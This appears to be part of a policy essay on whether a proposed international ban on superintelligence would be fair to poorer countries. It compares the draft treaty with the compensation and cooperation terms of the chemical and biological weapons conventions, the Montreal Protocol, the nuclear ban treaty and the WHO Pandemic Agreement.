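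A ban would help with Tammsaar's worry, because others would have time to catch up if the leaders stopped. It would do nothing about López's, since a village without electricity would still need it. Neither ambassador proposed a ban in these interviews. López described the Dialogue as the first platform at the United Nations for discussing AI governance. The Dialogue gives every government a place in the discussion but no vote on a treaty.

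### The call that Finland and Norway led

The September declaration that AI must stay under human control is the closest thing to a shared position on frontier AI among the governments of rich and poorer countries. It had the backing of 20 countries at its launch, as *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) confirms. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders, but two are from Finland and one is from the European Commission. Aguirre counts 22 countries. More could join later, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were not among them.

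Five of the 20 countries that originally signed count as poorer under the World Bank's July 2025 classification: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. All five are middle-income, so no low-income country signed at the launch. The five together have only about 4% of the people in poorer countries. The other signatories from outside Europe and its traditional allies were Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich.

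The leaders asked companies to test models before release and let independent experts examine them. They asked governments to agree on common standards, report serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trustworthy testing. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability. They wanted all this done without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. They did not ask for a ban. The new institution could one day administer one, but the signatories promised only to consider creating it.

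Aguirre welcomed the September calls but wanted more practical measures. He urged every country to require licences for AI systems, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities and bar companies from its market if they couldn't meet basic safety rules. A government without frontier AI can close its market without anyone's permission, which gives the European Union or India some power over AI companies but gives Malawi very little.

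A smaller group met in Paris in November and agreed to work on a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, none of which governs a poorer country: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. No African government took part in settling the first version, although American AI companies did. The signatories want to make test methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions, and others can still join.

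### Shanghai, the G77, Africa, India and Brazil

China offers developing countries a different forum. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Beijing was courting the Global South at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with training, infrastructure and its own ideas about global governance. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at the previous year's conference. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the 2026 conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". He thought countries should first have the chance to take part in the AI economy, and said Mongolia was ready to develop AI with China and others.

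Enkhbayar was speaking about regulation in general, and he no longer holds office. But a government that agreed with him would probably dislike MIRI's rules on research and training, which would apply to Mongolia before it had much of an AI industry to regulate.

At its 2023 summit in Havana, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates alongside China, rejected technological monopolies. It also said that states which dominate information technology should not use it to suppress the legitimate development of other states. The leaders were not discussing superintelligence, but the same objection could be made against a treaty that let Washington and Beijing veto a Kenyan training run, even though China took part in the summit.

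African governments have concentrated on building capacity. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, the African Union and dozens of governments endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, with money from public, private and charitable sources. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

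Brazil hosted the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India. Leaders at the summit called for global AI governance with the United Nations at its centre and for help to build capacity in developing countries. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

### A ban, a share or a voice

Governments without frontier AI could have asked for a ban, a share of what AI produces, or a role in setting the rules. The table compares their actual requests with MIRI's draft.

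| Demand | Who has made it | What MIRI's draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence | None of the governments above | A detailed ban that binds every member |
| A share of AI's benefits | India, the BRICS leaders and African governments | A phrase in the preamble about preserving access |
| A voice in the rules | DR Congo and the BRICS leaders | A representative on research rules and a review conference |

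The draft is most detailed on the one thing these governments have not requested, partly because it addresses a different problem from the one they have in mind. A minister who sees AI as an economic opportunity will ask for chips, while a researcher who expects it to kill everyone will ask for a halt. This doesn't mean that poorer countries oppose a ban. Most of them have no frontier company to restrain, and nobody has yet offered them a treaty. Summit speeches are also only a rough guide to what a government would accept in a negotiation, where it might trade a council seat for cheaper electricity.

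The demand for a voice may be the easiest to meet. Sharing costs money, and an exemption from the ban would be dangerous if MIRI is right about the risk. Letting all members vote on non-urgent amendments, or on the conditions for lifting the ban, would cost almost nothing and would not weaken the ban while it lasted. The superpowers would resist, presumably because they would lose some control. Britain may provide an early test. According to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's presidency of the G20. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and the African Union, so poorer countries would have far more seats in those talks than on MIRI's Council.

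### Different interests within the Global South

A seat for one developing country doesn't automatically represent the others. *The Differentiated Global South*, the title of a 2026 study by Cai and Guan, describes the governments in this debate well. India has a large software industry and may hope to train frontier models of its own, so it would lose more from a ban than most poorer countries and could ask for more in return. The United Arab Emirates is rich and is building very large data centres, so it would care about how many chips it could import and whether inspectors might switch them off. Kenya might care most about research and the freedom to train models in its own languages. Malawi could accept nearly any ceiling if somebody paid for electricity and internet connections.

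China negotiates alongside the G77 and presents itself as a partner of developing countries, but under MIRI's draft it would hold one of the two vetoes. It might use the veto to protect poorer countries from unreasonable American refusals. It would also have its own reasons to keep the Council small and to limit where new chip factories could open, so Kenya's government, for example, could not safely assume that China would speak for it.

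These differences affect what a fair offer would look like. A permanent seat on the Council might satisfy India but do nothing for Malawi, and money for Malawi's clinics would not persuade India to give up its ambitions. The middle powers' plan for a coalition would especially increase India's bargaining power, because the plan's population threshold is hard to reach without a very large country. Rotating seats among the regions would give smaller countries a turn, as on the Security Council, but India has sought a permanent seat there for decades and would probably want one on this Council too.

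## What earlier bans gave poorer countries in return

India stayed out of the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer until richer countries offered to help pay for replacing the banned chemicals. But poorer countries joined several other bans without any comparable payment, so governments will sometimes accept an equal ban on its own. Signing a treaty doesn't prove that a government thinks it is fair. Better evidence is whether the government kept complaining about the terms afterwards and whether it agreed to make the treaty stronger.

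### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Every UN member has joined except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ballpoint ink and textile dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. During the negotiations, developing countries worried that richer ones would use the ban as a reason to keep such chemicals from them. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention was meant to reassure them. Members must facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and they may not keep trade restrictions against one another that are incompatible with the Convention.

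The long dispute over this promise concerns the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries. Australia started it in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly from ingredients that Western companies sold. The members, now 42 countries and the European Union, require export licences for a shared list of chemicals, biological agents and equipment. When one member refuses a sale, the others consult it before approving an essentially identical one. A German supplier may therefore be unable to get a licence to sell a dye ingredient to a textile company in Pakistan, even though both countries belong to the Convention.

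Iran, Cuba and Pakistan have argued for decades that these controls break Article XI. The Group's members reply that the Convention also forbids helping anyone to acquire chemical weapons, so they have to check where the chemicals go. They add that they rarely refuse a sale. The wording can support either side, because Article XI rules out only restrictions that are incompatible with the Convention and does not specify which ones are.

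The critics have a better case on what the Group told them before they signed. In August 1992, as the negotiations were ending, Australia announced on the Group's behalf that members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the Convention. The controls remain in place more than thirty years later. India, a former critic, joined the Group in 2018. By then it had a large chemical industry and wanted recognition as a responsible exporter of sensitive technology, so its view of the controls seems to have depended partly on whether it was subject to them or applying them.

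Developing countries did get some benefits from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The organisation that runs it trains their chemists and engineers, and in 2023 it opened a technology centre near The Hague, funded largely by voluntary contributions from governments. These programmes are useful but small, and they do not help the textile company in Pakistan.

Almost every poorer country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention anyway. Most of them had no chemical weapons to give up. Joining also had advantages, because the Convention restricts members' sales of certain chemicals to non-members and lets members ask for help if they are attacked with chemical weapons. So the Convention is fairly good evidence that an equal ban can attract nearly every country without large payments.

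MIRI's draft treaty banning superintelligence wouldn't oblige anyone to sell AI chips, so the countries that make them could join and still keep their own export controls, as the Australia Group's members did. A government such as Vietnam's that wanted to avoid this would need a clause replacing the older controls, or at least a right to appeal refused sales to an independent body.

### Biological weapons

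The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains a similar promise in Article X, and governments have done even less to keep it. Members must facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for the peaceful use of biology, and cooperate in preventing disease. But the Convention created no organisation to do this work and no inspectors.

Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft also included a cooperation committee, which several developing countries hoped to use to challenge export controls. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 because it doubted that the inspections would detect violations and feared that the protocol would expose its companies' trade secrets and weaken export controls.

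Article X has depended on voluntary projects ever since. Members set up a small support office in 2006, and in 2011 they agreed to create a database matching requests for help with offers. In December 2022 they decided to develop a permanent mechanism for cooperation under Article X and another for reviewing new science, and gave the task to a working group. The group came close to agreement in December 2024 but didn't reach the consensus it needs to make decisions. It was still meeting in December 2026, when António Guterres warned it that AI could dramatically increase the biological threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

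The delay also hurts rich countries, because a laboratory that can quickly identify cholera can also help detect a deliberate outbreak. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture, which would matter a great deal in countries where most people farm.

Almost 190 countries belong to the Convention despite the neglect of Article X. But the neglect has made the treaty harder to strengthen, because many developing countries insist that inspections and cooperation move forward together. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid this kind of deadlock by letting the United States and China amend it by themselves, but poorer countries would then lose their main way of making richer ones keep a promise.

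### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Under the Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay meeting the limits by ten years, provided it stayed below that level in the meantime. Americans then used about 1.3 kilograms each. According to the Multilateral Fund Secretariat, developing countries' first target was to freeze their CFC use in 1999. Like rich countries, they eventually had to stop using CFCs altogether, and their deadline was 2010.

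China and India didn't join the Montreal Protocol at first. Rich countries had done nearly all the damage to the ozone layer, and the chemicals that would replace CFCs cost more and came mostly from a few Western companies. Both governments also expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator. Other countries had good reason to want China and India to join, because the two had about 1.9 billion people between them. At 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have used 570,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, roughly half of world use in 1986.

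In London in 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries pay into. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Access to the Fund was a major reason China joined, according to *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*.

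The Fund pays "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment and will spend $300,000 more on chemicals over the next two years, but saves $100,000 on maintenance. Its incremental cost is $1.2 million. The Fund wouldn't pay the factory for profits it might have made from CFCs, or pay a village that had never owned a refrigerator.

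*Financing for Climate* (2024) credits the Montreal Protocol with paying nearly all of developing countries' net costs and requiring both developed and developing countries to agree to every decision. The executive committee of the Protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members from each group. The 1990 amendment also recognised that poorer countries could meet their obligations only if the money and technology arrived. A country that didn't get enough help could notify the other members, who then couldn't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to decide what to do.

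Money alone didn't guarantee results. In China, paying for one project at a time left major loopholes, since a grant to convert one factory didn't stop another from expanding. The study of China's compliance found that funding whole sectors worked far better. Even then, researchers reported in 2019 that factories in eastern China had released large amounts of a CFC that the country had officially stopped making, so air monitoring was still necessary.

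By 2025, rich countries had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, and the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund has approved projects in 144 countries, and those countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, says the world has eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

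The payments have been small for such a result, averaging about $110 million a year for all 144 countries combined, roughly what the hypothetical package for Marenda alone would cost. The poorest countries got little of this money. Countries that used only small amounts of the chemicals received about $350 million in approved funding, against $3.7 billion for the others. This distribution fits two of the three grounds for sharing, compensation and inducement, much better than it fits the third, a duty to the poor.

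Rich countries are also giving less. In November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, but only $360 million of that is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The previous budget, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, included about $526 million of new contributions. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate, but many delegates said it didn't reflect what countries need, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports.

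The Protocol has nevertheless been far easier to strengthen than the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2016 its members extended it to HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but turned out to warm the climate. Almost all countries bound by the extension have met their first targets, and developing countries' use of HFCs began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

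### Money or the threat of lost trade

The Fund may get too much credit for countries joining the Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the main incentive was the Protocol's ban on trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because members had their own reasons to block that trade. If factories had moved to countries outside the treaty, members would have lost business without saving the ozone layer.

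The order of events doesn't show whether the trade ban or the money persuaded China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. The trade ban was already in the 1987 text, and both countries stayed out until rich countries offered money. But a trade ban becomes more threatening as more countries join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed in 1992, when its potential market was shrinking and it had been promised payments.

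An invented example shows how the two incentives work together. Suppose a country could earn $100 million from exporting refrigerators, and replacing its CFCs would cost $70 million. While treaty members make up half its market, staying out costs it $50 million in lost exports, so it stays out. Once they make up 90%, staying out costs it $90 million, so it joins even if nobody pays it. If a fund covers $60 million of the replacement cost, it joins in both cases.

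Barrett's best support comes from places that followed the rules without the Fund's money. South Korea at first used too much of the chemicals to qualify as a developing country under the treaty, but it depended on exports and joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join because it isn't a UN member, yet it applied the limits anyway to protect its trade. For big exporters, the trade threat was probably enough. It would have worked less well on a country that mainly wanted refrigerators for its own people and could make the chemicals itself, as India could. China and India probably needed both the threat and the money, or at least joined years earlier because of the money.

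A trade threat and the Fund can both get a country to sign, but they differ in fairness. Leaving aside the benefit of an intact ozone layer, the country in the example loses $70 million if it joins because of a threat and $10 million if it joins with the Fund's help. Barrett warns that harsh trade restrictions would lack legitimacy if they enforced an unfair agreement, and might start a trade war. This matters for MIRI's draft, which includes a strong trade threat but nothing like the Fund.

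### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest precedent for poorer countries wanting an equal ban for its own sake. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it at the United Nations, most of them in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It forbids every member to develop, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows some members to keep them.

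These countries gave up almost nothing by making the new promise. Nearly all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many also belonged to regional treaties that keep such weapons out of Africa, Latin America or the South Pacific. They wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same rule, after waiting almost fifty years for them to disarm. Some had suffered from nuclear testing, including Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested weapons.

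The treaty banning nuclear weapons requires members to help people harmed by those weapons and clean up contaminated land, and requires other members to assist them if they can. But the country where the victims live is primarily responsible, and the countries that carried out the tests have not joined. At the first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, members agreed to set up a mechanism for helping victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

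This history partly supports the defenders of an equal ban on superintelligence. Poorer countries don't need compensation to object to a danger that others impose on them, and many of them value equal rules. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban treaty, so it hasn't removed any warheads. The treaty also expressly protects the right to civilian nuclear power, while the draft ban on superintelligence would restrict far more ordinary industry and research.

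### Vaccines in return for viruses

The Pandemic Agreement is the most recent test of whether poorer countries can get a binding promise to share, though it isn't a ban. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted it in May 2025, when many developing countries were still angry that rich ones had bought up vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Under the WHO pandemic agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies that used them would give WHO 10% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic and supply another 10% at affordable prices, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) lists a fixed share as one of developing countries' main requests. They got less on technology transfer, which will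 happen only on "mutually agreed" terms. Third World Resurgence criticizes the agreement for relying heavily on voluntary commitments outside the system for sharing pathogens and vaccines.

Even if companies delivered all the doses due to WHO, poorer countries would have far fewer per person than the rest of the world. Suppose companies make a billion doses in the first months of a pandemic, WHO sends its 200 million to poorer countries, and the rest of the world buys the other 800 million. Poorer countries have about two-thirds of the world's people, so they would get about 4 doses per 100 people, while the rest of the world would get about 30.

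None of this is in force. The Assembly left the details of the exchange to an annex, which governments must adopt before they can sign the Agreement. The Agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The annex was due in May 2026, but governments missed the deadline and gave themselves another year.

The main dispute is about contracts, which are needed because a treaty binds governments but not vaccine makers. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that in December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts requiring anyone who received a pathogen to provide benefits in return. African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and users to accept binding terms early. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and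 databases under more flexible rules. It accepts some binding contracts but fears that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and tempt people to bypass the system.

When talks resumed in September 2026, nearly all the developing-country blocs asked for legal certainty. Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries that includes much of the Middle East, rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" as a substitute (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round ended without consensus, though delegates saw some convergence (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, governments again committed to finishing the annex by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS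 Annex*).

Developing countries can bargain hard over vaccines because they have virus samples that rich countries need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu virus, since companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with an agreement specifically on influenza. Countries without frontier AI mostly have nothing so useful to withhold. An American promise of access to AI models would also mean little to a clinic in Nairobi unless it bound the companies that own the models.

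### The five treaties compared

| Treaty | What it promised | Binding? | Funded? | Delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Exchange of chemicals and knowledge | Yes, but vague | Modestly, partly by donations | Training, but export controls remain |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Exchange in peaceful biology | Yes, but vague | Barely | Scattered projects |
| Montreal Protocol | More time and the cost of switching | Yes | Yes, $3.9 billion paid by 2025 | Yes |
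| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Help for victims and contaminated land | Yes, but vague | No trust fund yet | Very little |
| Pandemic Agreement | A share of vaccines, treatments and tests | Not yet in force | Not yet | Not yet |

Poorer countries joined all three weapons bans without getting much in return. The ozone treaty was the only ban that required them to give up something they were using and planned to use much more, and the only one that paid them properly. China and India could also have ruined it by staying out. Five treaties can't prove a rule, but they fit the idea that governments pay other countries to join a ban when joining is expensive for those countries and their refusal could ruin it.

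If that pattern holds, India would probably be well compensated for joining a ban on superintelligence, while Malawi would probably get something like Article X, a generous promise with no funding. A mostly unfunded promise might well be enough to get Malawi to sign, as it was for the weapons bans. But those bans took so little from the countries that joined that the lack of payment is poor evidence that a superintelligence ban would be fair without it.

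### How superintelligence differs

Nobody would have to give up a superintelligence, because nobody has one, just as the nuclear treaty didn't require countries that never had warheads to give any up. The promise is therefore easy to make, but any loss is hard to measure. The Multilateral Fund could visit a refrigerator factory and price the new equipment, while a fund for AI would have to guess what a university in Nairobi might have discovered through research it was no longer allowed to do.

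Superintelligence also has no substitute that AI companies could sell instead. After 1987, refrigerators could run on other chemicals, and the companies that had made CFCs were well placed to sell them. Barrett counts this among the reasons why protecting the ozone layer was unusually easy. Existing AI models could do many ordinary jobs, but they couldn't supply the medicine that Bostrom expects from a successful launch of superintelligence. The Fund could pay a factory once to change refrigerants, because the factory then had little reason to switch back. But the temptation to build a superintelligence would last as long as the ban, so payments to keep countries in the treaty might have to continue for just as long.

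The chips, data centres and research on training methods needed to build a superintelligence have far more civilian uses than CFCs did. They are more like the chemicals on the Australia Group's list, except that more of the economy depends on them. A member that refused to trade in CFCs withheld a few chemicals and the products containing them, but a refusal to sell advanced chips could hold back a country's hospitals, banks and universities. The same kind of threat would therefore do much more damage to people who had no part in their government's decision.

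Some of the ozone treaty's methods would still work for a ban on superintelligence. The ban could not safely start ten years later for Kenya, but Kenya could have extra time for some of the paperwork. A cluster of 20 H100s would need about four years to reach MIRI's ceiling, so a two-year delay in registering it would carry little risk if the country had few other chips. A poorer country could not be allowed to break the ban itself when donors fail to pay, so the penalty would have to fall on the donors. Under the United Nations Charter, a country that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. A superintelligence treaty could similarly suspend a donor's veto over non-urgent changes, though the United States and China would have to agree to that before anyone signed.
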